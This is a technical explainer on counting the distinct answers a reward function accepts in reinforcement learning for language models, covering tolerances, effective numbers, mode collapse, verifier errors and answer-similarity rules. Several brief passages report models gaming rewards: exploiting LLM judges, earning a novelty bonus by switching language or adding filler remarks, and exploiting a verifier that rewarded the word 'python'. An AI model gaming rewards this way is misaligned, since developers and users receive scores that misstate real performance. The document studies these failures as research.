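# Estimating How Many Distinct Answers a Reward Function Accepts

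## What is being counted and why it matters for training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring the answers it writes and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from a reward function, or evaluator, which can be a rule, a program or another model. A verifier is a reward function that checks answers mechanically, for example by running code against tests, and usually returns only correct or incorrect. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its scores from a verifier and is widely used for mathematics and programming.

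The policy is the model being trained. For counting purposes, it is a probability distribution over answers. Given the same prompt a thousand times, it returns some answers often, some rarely and most never. The reference model is the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began.

Often more than one answer earns the top score. Suppose someone asks for a lunch made from what is in the cupboard, with enough protein and no nuts. Either rice with lentils or an omelette would do. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) turns this kind of request into a test called PantryPlan, one of five problem types in its benchmark, ModeBench. PantryPlan's verifier checks stock, weights, nutrient limits and dietary restrictions with exact arithmetic. A prompt has about 18 workable sets of ingredients on average, and some have as many as 40. The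 verifier does not check taste, so an unappetizing lunch can pass.

For most prompts, nobody can read every possible answer, so the number of good ones has to be estimated, usually from a sample of a model's answers. Most of the confusion about these estimates starts because the sample depends on the model as much as on the reward function. The number matters because developers can train a model either to score as high as possible or to spread its outputs across the good answers, and the second goal only makes sense if there is more than one good answer.

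### Accepted answers and modes

Two decisions turn scores into a count. One is how close to the best score an answer must come. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The accepted set at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$A_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, y : r(x,y) \ge \max_{y'} r(x,y') - \varepsilon \,\}.$$

With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, any tolerance below 1 accepts exactly the correct answers. With graded scores, the set of accepted answers depends on the tolerance, which someone has to choose. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device in a training method, with a threshold for "goodness" set at or below the best reward.

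The other decision is a rule of sameness. Two recipes that list the same ingredients in a different order are different strings of text, but they are the same lunch. A rule of sameness sorts the accepted answers into groups. Each group is a mode, and the count of modes is the number of groups. PantryPlan's rule looks only at which ingredients a meal uses and ignores the quantities. (In statistics a mode is a peak of a probability curve. Here it is a group of accepted answers, and it still counts as a mode if no model ever writes one of them.)

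A small problem from graph theory shows how much the count depends on the rule. A proper colouring gives each vertex, or point, of a graph a colour so that no two joined vertices match. With three colours and three vertices, each joined to the other two, the first vertex can have any of the three colours, the second either of the remaining two, and the third only the one left. That gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 proper colourings. A verifier accepts those six and rejects the other 21 possible assignments.

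The six colourings of the triangle are six different plans if the colours stand for something, such as three exam rooms, but they count as one if all that matters is which vertices share a colour. Graph theorists often count the second way. For example, *Lower Bounds and properties for the average number of colors* (2021) treats two colourings as equivalent when they split the vertices into the same colour classes, and all six colourings of the triangle put each vertex in its own class. The verifier accepts the same six strings under either count. d'Aliberti and colleagues count different colour assignments as different modes, which suits their prompts because those fix the colours of some vertices in advance.

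### Three numbers

Now take a policy that answers the triangle prompt with one particular colouring 90% of the time and with each of the other five 2% of the time. Suppose that renaming colours does count. "How many answers are there?" then has three readings:

- Modes the reward function accepts: six. No model enters into this number. It depends on the prompt, the reward function, the tolerance and the rule of sameness.
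- Modes the policy can produce: also six, given patience. For a real language model this number needs a stated budget of attempts, because such models give at least a minute probability to almost any string.
- Modes the policy does produce: this depends on how many answers someone draws. Eight draws will show about 1.7 different colourings on average, and a hundred draws about 5.3.

In the toy case these figures converge as the number of draws increases. With real models the gaps can be large. d'Aliberti and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answer 128 of their harder colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings. Anyone judging by those samples would conclude that each problem had one solution.

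The line between what a model can produce and what it does produce is harder to draw. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) uses the term "empirical support" for what a model reaches within a given number of attempts. Its results show that this number can change which model does better, so the definition has to include it. On some puzzle tasks, a model trained with RLVR solves more questions than the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model solves more when both get more attempts. These results count questions solved, not modes per question, though the same reversal could happen with modes.

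*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) gets closer to counting routes. It compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, with 256 attempts at each of 200 grade-school word problems. Both versions solved nearly every problem at least once, but the base model used about 9 different first calculations per problem and the trained model used 2.2. The study also gives the trained model a first calculation that the base model had used and has it finish the solution from there. A model may be able to finish a route that it never starts on its own, so a claim about what a policy "can produce" should say whether the policy had help.

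Each estimation method measures something different. Counting the distinct accepted answers in a sample measures what the policy does produce at that sample size. Statistical extrapolation uses the number of these answers that appeared only once or twice to estimate how many more the same policy would produce with further sampling, so it estimates what the policy can produce. It misses accepted answers to which the policy gives almost no probability. Finding those requires a search with other models, altered prompts or a solver program, and a search usually gives a lower bound on the number of answers the reward function accepts. That number is known exactly for small problems like the triangle, where someone has listed every solution, so these problems can be used to measure how far the other methods fall short.

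### Effective numbers

"Six colourings" and "nearly always the same colouring" are both true of the example policy, and a plain count conveys only the first. Ecologists have the same trouble with a forest of six tree species in which nine trees in ten are oaks. Their answer is the effective number of species: how many equally common species would give the same value on a chosen index of diversity. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that three popular measures (the plain count, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index) fit into one continuous family and differ only in how far they include or ignore the rare species. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), writes the family, now known as Hill numbers, as

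$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of mode $i$ among the policy's accepted answers, and the order $q$ sets the weight on common modes. At $q = 1$ the formula breaks down, but its limit is the exponential of Shannon entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. For the triangle:

| Order | What it computes | One colouring at 90%, five at 2% | All six equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
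| 0 | Plain count of modes | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | 1.63 | 6 |
| 2 | One divided by the sum of squared shares | 1.23 | 6 |

The order-two figure is 1/(0.9² + 5 × 0.02²) = 1/0.812 ≈ 1.23. The sum, 0.812, is the chance that two accepted answers, drawn independently, belong to the same mode. d'Aliberti and colleagues use this version, and "effective number of modes" means order two unless qualified. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which groups language models' claims by meaning, uses order one.

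Jost objects to reporting the entropy itself because entropy is not a count. Eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4 bits, although most people would call the second community twice as diverse. The corresponding Hill numbers are 8 and 16. More generally, splitting every species into two equal halves doubles a Hill number of any order, so ratios between Hill numbers are meaningful comparisons of diversity.

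The order still has to fit the purpose. If training eliminated the five rare colourings, the order-two number would fall only from 1.23 to 1, while the plain count would fall from 6 to 1. The order-two number is a fair guide to what a user who asks twice will see, but a poor check on whether the alternatives survived training.

The effective number has two further limits at any order. It covers only accepted answers, so a policy that fails half the time can have the same effective number as one that never fails, and accuracy needs to be measured separately. The usual formula also treats any two modes as completely different. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, object that this makes six species of barnacle as diverse as six dramatically different species, and they propose a version that includes a similarity score for each pair.

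The most important limit here is that an effective number describes a policy. A reward function accepts answers without assigning them frequencies, so it has no shares to put into the formula. Suppose the example policy kept its most common mode at 90% but divided the other 10% among a thousand accepted modes. Its effective number would still round to 1.23, so a low effective number is compatible with either six accepted modes or 1,001.

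### The two training objectives

Standard training algorithms such as PPO and GRPO maximize the expected score, which is the average score over the answers the policy gives, often minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On the triangle prompt, a policy that always gives the same colouring and one that uses all six equally both have a perfect expected score. In practice, training tends to drift toward a single colouring, which researchers call mode collapse, but they disagree about the cause. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute it to the expected-reward objective itself. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute it to the dynamics of training, where a mode with a small early lead is sampled more often and so reinforced more.

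A distribution-matching objective starts from a target distribution and trains the policy to reproduce it. In *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an answer's target probability is proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, where $\beta$ controls how sharply the target concentrates on high-scoring answers. *GFlowRL* (2026) describes the same principle. Answers with equal scores then get equal probability, so each of the six colourings should come up equally often. This equality holds per answer, not per mode, so a lunch that can be written up in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the share of a lunch with one wording. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer specify the target proportions directly instead of deriving them from the reward, for uses such as generating synthetic data.

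The number of modes a reward function accepts may not be enough to decide which training objective to use. If it accepts one mode, maximizing looks sufficient. If it accepts eighteen lunches, a maximizing policy can drop seventeen of them without lowering its score, and Zhu and colleagues argue that reward-maximizing methods do neglect valid but less frequent lines of reasoning in this way. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected distribution matching to do better on moral dilemmas, which appear to have many defensible answers. Instead, the best reward-maximizing method beat FlowRL, a distribution-matching method, with an average score of 0.67 against 0.61 in one typical comparison. They explain the result with plots in which high-scoring moral answers cluster more tightly than high-scoring answers to mathematics problems.

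That result is weaker evidence about the number of modes than it looks. Variety does not raise an average score, so it could not have been what gave FlowRL the higher one. The plots show only where one set of responses fell, so they can't be used to determine how many other answers the scoring rubric would have accepted.

Reward maximization and distribution matching are also less distinct than their names suggest. GX-Chen and colleagues show that maximizing reward with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model is a form of distribution matching, with a target that keeps equally rewarded answers in the proportions they had in the reference model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar property for reward maximization under a different constraint. If the reference model already favours one colouring of the triangle by 45 to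 1, a perfectly executed run of penalized reward maximization preserves that ratio, however many colourings the verifier accepts.

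## Which answers count as accepted

The triangle is an easy case because its verifier returns only 1 or 0 and is always correct. With graded scores, the count also depends on the tolerance. Nearly all reward functions also pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. Either the choice of tolerance or these errors can change the count tenfold or more, apart from any sampling error.

### Choosing a tolerance

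Suppose a judge scores travel plans out of 100. The best plan has 20 details, and each has a slightly worse alternative that costs one point. With a tolerance of zero, only the best plan is accepted. A tolerance of one point adds the 20 plans with one detail changed, making 21. Two points gives 211 plans, three gives 1,351 and five gives 21,700. The count rises this steeply because small losses combine in many ways, and most long answers have plenty of details that could be slightly worse. (How many of the 21,700 differ in substance depends on the rule of sameness, which may need a similarity threshold of its own.)

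Statisticians meet the same problem with predictive models. Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the fact that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and the Rashomon set is the set of all models within a chosen tolerance of the best one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, produced the first complete list of such a set for small decision trees, which predict a label by asking a short series of yes-or-no questions. They give each tree a cost, made up of its error rate plus a penalty for each endpoint, and a tree $t$ belongs to the set if

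$$\text{cost}(t) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{cost}(t_{\text{best}}).$$

The tolerance here is a percentage of the lowest cost, not a fixed number of points. The program builds trees piece by piece and works out the lowest cost that any completion of a partial tree could have. If that cost is outside the tolerance, it discards all the completions at once. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, one setting gave $10^{12}$ trees with costs within 15% of the lowest.

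Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, wrote a faster program that lists the trees from best to worst, so it can show how the set grows. These are the smallest tolerances that gave at least the stated number of trees on three of their datasets:

| Dataset | 10 trees | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
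| tic-tac-toe | 1% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| spect | 0% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| hypothyroid | 16% | 19% | 34% | 39% | 54% | 58% |

On the first two datasets, the set grows roughly tenfold for every two or three percentage points of added tolerance. A tolerance of 16% gives ten trees on hypothyroid and more than a million on spect, so a tolerance that seems reasonable for one problem may not suit another. Some of the counted trees include a question where both replies lead to the same prediction, so the number of trees that behave differently is smaller.

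A theorem in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives a general reason for this growth. Under its assumptions, the number of models within tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $B(\varepsilon)^N$, where $N$ is the number of data records and the base $B$ rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 at a large tolerance. With 100 records, a base of 1.05 gives about 130 models and a base of 1.10 about 13,800. The details of the travel plan play much the same role as the records, so the count is more sensitive to the tolerance when an answer has more separate places for a small flaw.

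Arslan and colleagues note that the right tolerance is rarely known in advance. For language models, the practical response is to report the count at several tolerances. If the count stays at three modes for tolerances from one point to five, the choice of tolerance hardly matters. If it changes with the tolerance, as it did for the travel plan, a single count mostly reflects the tolerance chosen. Reporting several counts would also suit the moral dilemmas in the previous section, where a judge scored the answers against a rubric.

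The best score can also be uncertain. A verifier's top score is known, but the best value of an open-ended score is often only the highest found so far. If a later search finds a better answer, the threshold rises and some previously accepted answers no longer count.

### Noise in the score

Suppose the travel judge's score for the same plan varies between readings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so plans that score 91 and 89 may well be equally good. If the tolerance is smaller than the evaluator's error, which answers are accepted depends partly on chance.

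Even a tolerance equal to the error can be too strict, because the threshold depends on the highest of many noisy scores. If we score 100 equally good plans once each, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 5 points too high on average, and a tolerance of 2 points will accept only about eight plans. Averaging 16 scores per plan would cut the standard deviation to 0.5 points, which allows a much smaller tolerance.

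Scoring the same answer repeatedly reveals only the errors that vary from one scoring to the next. Some reward models give identical text the same score every time, but Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that scores can vary substantially when only the surface wording changes. Rewording some answers without changing their content and measuring how much the scores change gives a better estimate of this kind of error. Both checks could miss a consistent preference, such as one for confident answers, and finding it requires comparing the scores with careful human grades.

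Noise in the judge's scores limits how precise any count can be. In the travel example, if the judge has an error of 2 points, the number of equally good plans could be one or 211.

### Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail

A correct-or-incorrect verifier needs no tolerance, but it can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based mathematics checkers, which compare a final answer with an answer key, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected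 16.2% of the right ones.

False rejections usually happen because a correct answer appears in an unexpected form. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these errors to ordinary words in the model's answer or in the answer key. In its audit of about 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers make more of these errors as the models they check get stronger. Language-model judges are more accurate on fixed test sets, but a model in training can learn to exploit them.

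Code tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, since a few tests can't cover every case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Of the sampled programs that passed those tests, 15.3% failed a larger set of about 105 tests per exercise.

Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. A count based on the stricter tests would include fewer wrong programs but might miss some correct approaches entirely.

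### A worked example and an audit

These rates are mostly shares of answers, and they can be badly misleading about modes. Suppose a programming problem has 20 correct modes and 2,000 wrong ones, and a very large sample contains all of them. The verifier always fails two of the correct modes (10%) and always passes 40 of the wrong ones (2%). It therefore accepts 58 modes, 18 of them correct. The raw count is almost three times the true count of 20, and more than two-thirds of the accepted modes are wrong.

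Suppose the policy answers correctly 90% of the time and spreads its answers evenly within each group. The accepted correct modes then make up 81% of all its answers, and the accepted wrong modes only 0.2%. So 99.8% of accepted *answers* are correct, although only 31% of accepted *modes* are. The percentages differ because there are far more wrong modes than correct ones, and each accepted mode adds one to the count however rarely it comes up. These rare errors barely affect the effective number of modes, which is about 18.1.

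An audit can correct the plain count. If an auditor draws 20 of the 58 accepted modes at random, checks one answer from each by hand, and finds seven correct, the estimate is 58 × 7/20 ≈ 20 correct accepted modes. The 95% interval is wide, from 11 to 31, because the auditor checked so few modes. The auditor has to sample modes rather than answers, because a random draw of 20 accepted answers would probably contain no wrong ones, and the auditor would conclude that all 58 modes were sound.

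The audit has not yet dealt with correct modes that the verifier rejected. If tests on known correct solutions show that it rejects a fraction $\rho$ of correct modes, the full estimate is

$$\hat G = A \times \frac{g}{m} \times \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $A$ is the number of accepted modes, $m$ the number audited and $g$ the number found correct. Here it gives 20.3/0.9 ≈ 22.6, against a true value of 20. The correction for $\rho$ is the weaker part, because the known solutions may not resemble the ones that the verifier rejects. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

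The example also assumes that the verifier gives every answer in a mode the same verdict. If its errors are random instead, and each wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing, a wrong mode sampled 100 times has an 87% chance of passing at least once. If one accepted answer is enough to count a mode, more sampling would eventually let in nearly all the wrong modes. Checking several answers from each mode and taking the majority verdict mostly removes this problem, but it doesn't correct errors that recur every time.

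Zhang's audit shows how much the estimate of wrong programs depends on the auditor's rules. During training, 2,821 programs passed the original MBPP tests but failed a larger test set. Zhang classified all of them and found that 47.57% were truly wrong, so counting every failure on the larger set as wrong would have roughly doubled the number of wrong programs. Many of the others had failed because the extra tests were defective, used invalid inputs or expected a different convention. As the audit rules excused more of these cases, the estimate fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%.

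The share of disputed programs that were wrong rose to 80.8% when Zhang gave each exercise equal weight, because the exercises with the most disputed programs had a smaller share of real errors. Removing duplicate code only reduced the number of wrong programs from 1,342 to 1,307. In the exercise with the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 wrong programs had different code. Counting modes by program text would give 55 for that exercise, while counting them by program output could give far fewer.

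### Good and bad modes during training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a mathematical model of what training does to correct and wrong modes when the verifier is noisy. A prompt has $K$ good modes and $M$ bad ones. The verifier passes a good answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a bad one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), deciding afresh each time. What matters most is the difference,

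$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that passes good and bad answers equally often has $J = 0$. Let $p$ be the policy's total probability of a bad answer, $y_i$ the share of good mode $i$ among good answers, and $z_j$ the share of bad mode $j$ among bad answers. With no penalty for leaving the reference model, the average effect of GRPO training is

$$\dot p = -\kappa\, p(1-p)\Big(\sum_i y_i^2 + \sum_j z_j^2\Big),$$

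$$\dot y_i = \kappa\, y_i\Big(y_i - \sum_k y_k^2\Big), \qquad \dot z_j = -\kappa\, z_j\Big(z_j - \sum_k z_k^2\Big).$$

The dots mean rates of change, and $\kappa$ is a speed with the same sign as $J$. If $J$ is positive, the bad share shrinks toward zero, and noise only slows this down. If $J$ is negative, training makes the policy worse.

The second equation describes mode collapse. A good mode grows only if its share exceeds the sum of squared shares, which is one divided by the effective number of modes. With three good modes at 40%, 35% and 25%, that sum is 0.345, so the first two grow and the third shrinks. As the largest mode grows, the sum rises, and soon the second mode starts to shrink too. Except in exact ties, only the mode that started largest remains. For the bad modes the sign is reversed, so their shares even out while their total share falls.

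Wrongly accepted answers can inflate a count of modes during training. Suppose a policy has collapsed to one good mode but still answers wrongly 10% of the time, with its wrong answers spread evenly over 1,000 bad modes. If the verifier accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a thousand draws would give about 20 accepted bad modes and one good one. The raw count of about 21 would make the policy look varied, although the effective number of modes is about 1.05. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the modeled share of bad answers levels off above zero, so these false modes never disappear completely.

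Rad and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on the first try before training. After 1,410 steps, the results were:

| $J$ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
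| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction around $J = 0$ fits the model. The two rows at 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. The table reports accuracy, so it does not test the predictions about individual modes.

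Real verifier errors also tend to persist. A weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time, so that program earns the same reward as a correct one. In the theoretical model, it then behaves like a good mode and could even be the one that survives. Zhang found no sign of wrong programs taking over in 400 training steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set stayed near 15%, and the untrained model was already making the same kinds of errors.

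Other verifier errors do come to dominate the policy's answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and first-try accuracy fell from 85.6% with a clean verifier to 0.6%. They recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training. Accepted modes should be counted the same way, because an audit of the untrained model's answers may miss mistakes that the trained model has learned to make.

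## When two accepted answers are the same

In an example from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for one shop to try first for a leather wallet. Four answers from a trained model suggest Fossil, Bellroy, Coach, and Bellroy again for different reasons. These count as three distinct answers if only the shop matters and four if the reasons matter too. The paper treats the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, but a shopper might well consider them the same.

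Most rules for deciding whether answers are the same work in two steps. The first compares two answers and gives a verdict or a similarity score, and the second uses these results to group the answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes three common comparisons (mutual entailment, a language model as judge, and embedding similarity) as versions of one relation, which should match "10 cents" with "$0.10". In practice the three often give different results, and the grouping step can change the number of distinct answers even when every comparison stays the same.

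### Identities and shared words

The simplest rule is to give each answer a label and count answers with the same label as one mode. A verifier that already parses each answer can return the label with its verdict, as ModeBench's verifiers do. This rule doesn't compare answers with each other, so their order doesn't matter and there is no similarity threshold to choose. But the label distinguishes answers only by the features its designer chose. Under PantryPlan's label, for example, a lunch that is nearly all rice and one that is nearly all lentils count as the same. For a mathematics problem, the obvious label is the final answer, which puts all correct solutions in one group regardless of method. A travel plan or a short story has no obvious label.

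Word overlap works on any text. It breaks each answer into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, and measures how many of them two answers share:

$$d_n(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|G_n(a) \cap G_n(b)|}{|G_n(a) \cup G_n(b)|},$$

where $G_n(a)$ is the collection of n-grams in answer $a$. Take two-word runs. "The capital is Paris" and "It is Paris" share one run out of four, so their distance is 0.75. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share two out of four, so theirs is 0.5. The contradictory answers come out closer than the two that agree.

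Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found the same problem in full mathematics solutions. They reworded solutions without changing the method, for example by writing $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$. After these small edits, solutions with the same method were farther apart than unedited solutions with different methods. Correct solutions to the same problem also share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and standard set-up steps, whatever their method. The more of this text the solutions shared, the worse word overlap was at telling methods apart.

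Word counts can also miss a collapse in variety. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, the average number of distinct answers on a test of variety fell from 5.28 to 2.08, according to a classifier trained on human judgments. The share of distinct four-word runs fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. When they rewarded unusual four-word runs in mathematics training, the model often earned the bonus by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

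### Embeddings and entailment

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The standard comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false statements by models that answer questions about images, links answers whose similarity reaches a threshold and treats each set of linked answers as one group. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) adds the question to each answer before embedding it, because a one-word answer has little meaning alone.

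The main weakness of comparing answers by embedding similarity is that two answers on the same topic can score as similar even when they state different facts. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) changed only the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers. A general-purpose embedding model gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. With a threshold of 0.9, many of those pairs would probably count as the same answer.

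Mutual entailment is a stricter test, under which two answers count as the same if each follows from the other. A natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, usually checks this. Mutual entailment is the basis of semantic entropy, a measure of how much a language model's answers differ in meaning. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) describe sampling several answers, grouping them by mutual entailment, and computing the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares. The exponential of that entropy is the order-one effective number from the first section, except that semantic entropy normally includes wrong answers as well as accepted ones.

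Entailment tends to make the opposite error from embeddings, separating answers that agree. "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" entails "It is Paris", but the reverse holds only if the question is known. When Hoche and colleagues used NLI models to compare correct answers of very different lengths, the average similarity was only 0.29. A model that sometimes writes one line and sometimes a paragraph could therefore appear to have several modes when it has one. *VISTA* (2026) uses a language model for the entailment check and tells it to ignore differences in wording or detail, which should help.

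Long answers cause a further problem. In some of its runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before comparing them. That length is enough for short factual answers, but the cut would remove most of a mathematics solution.

Researchers developed most of these methods to catch wrong answers to questions with one right answer, which limits how well they work for counting accepted modes. Hoche and colleagues, for instance, trained an embedding model that improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings. In their training data, all correct answers to a question count as equivalent. That is reasonable for the capital of France, but for the lunch prompt it would put all eighteen accepted lunches into a single mode. HEDGE has a similar limitation. It sets its threshold to make error detection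 as accurate as possible, and people might draw the line between two good answers somewhere else.

### From pairs to groups

Suppose a comparison matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A's group, C is compared only with A and starts a new group, and the count is two. If B arrives first, A and C both join its group and the count is one. *VISTA* compares every pair and groups all answers connected by a chain of matches, so the count is one in any order.

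Even a low error rate in the comparisons can produce a wrong count with either method. Chaining removes the effect of order but makes false matches more harmful, because a single one between two modes merges them. Suppose a sample has two real modes with ten answers each. If each of the 100 pairs with one answer from each mode has an independent 2% chance of a false match, the chance of a merger is 87%. Comparing answers with representatives is more vulnerable to missed matches. If each comparison between two answers from the same mode has a 5% chance of missing the match, a ten-answer mode has a 37% chance of splitting.

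Chemists searching for new molecules often use a greedy threshold count. They describe each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of its structural features. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either, so one minus this similarity is the same kind of distance as in the word-overlap formula. The count keeps the first accepted molecule, then keeps each later one only if it is at least a chosen distance from all those already kept. The number kept is the number of modes.

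In a small example, five accepted molecules, A to E, have four features each. A has features 1 to 4, B has 2 to 5, C has 3 to 6, D has 4 to 7 and E has 5 to 8. Neighbours such as A and B share three of their five combined features, so their distance is 0.40. The distance is 0.67 for molecules two places apart, 0.86 for three places and 1 for four.

| Minimum distance | Order A, B, C, D, E | Order B, A, C, D, E | Order C, A, B, D, E |
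|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a minimum distance of 0.5, starting with A allows C and E to be kept as well, which gives three modes. Starting with B rules out A and C, and keeping D then rules out E, which leaves two. Linking every pair of molecules closer than 0.5 would put all five in one group, because each is that close to the next. The number of modes therefore depends on the grouping method and the order in which molecules are considered, even at the same threshold.

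Taking the highest-scoring molecules first makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't help when all accepted answers have the same score. Finding the largest set of molecules that are all far enough apart removes the effect of order, but it can be very slow for a large sample and still needs a threshold. For most purposes, running the greedy count in many random orders and reporting the range is enough.

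### Does the definition change which method wins?

*Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) compared several definitions of a mode while testing local search as a way to improve GFlowNets, models trained to sample objects in proportion to their reward. By the paper's main count, adding local search to a standard GFlowNet raised the number of modes found from 706 to 5,228 on a protein-binding task, from 699 to 793 on a small-molecule task, and from 10 to 32 on one of the RNA-sequence tasks.

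They then changed the definition of a mode, using the greedy Tanimoto count for the small molecules and local optima for RNA. An RNA sequence was a local optimum if no sequence within a given number of letter changes scored higher. These sequences have 14 letters, so each has 42 neighbours one change away and 861 within two changes. The permitted number of changes acts as a similarity threshold, since widening the neighbourhood can reduce the number of local optima but never increase it.

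Their method found the most modes under every definition tested. The ranking of the older methods depended more on the definition. One of them, GTB, did better against its rivals when the count excluded similar molecules. A change of definition may therefore erase a small lead but leave a large one intact, and the number 5,228 means little without the definition used to count it.

The local-optimum rule also needs graded scores. Under a correct-or-incorrect verifier, no neighbour can score higher than an accepted answer, so every accepted answer would be a local optimum and the rule would not group any answers together.

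### Measuring variety without a threshold

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid drawing a line between "same" and "different". Their measure starts from a table $K$ of similarities between all $n$ answers in a sample, where each answer has similarity 1 with itself. Dividing the table by $n$ and finding its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives numbers that are never negative and add up to 1, as long as the similarity function meets a standard mathematical condition (positive semidefiniteness). The score treats these numbers as if they were the shares of separate modes:

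$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The score is 2 if the answers have nothing in common, 1.75 if $s = 0.5$, and 1 if they are identical. For $n$ answers, it ranges from 1 to $n$, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes in its survey of such measures. If the answers fall into groups with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares and the score equals the order-one effective number.

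*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to Hill numbers of other orders. The order-two version is one divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. The five molecules above have a Vendi score of 3.58 at order one and 2.90 at order two, regardless of the sequence in which they are listed.

The difficulty now lies in choosing the similarity function. At the average similarities that Hoche and colleagues measured, two contradictory answers would score 1.20 instead of the correct 2 with the embedding model, and two answers that agree would score 1.92 instead of the correct 1 with the NLI models.

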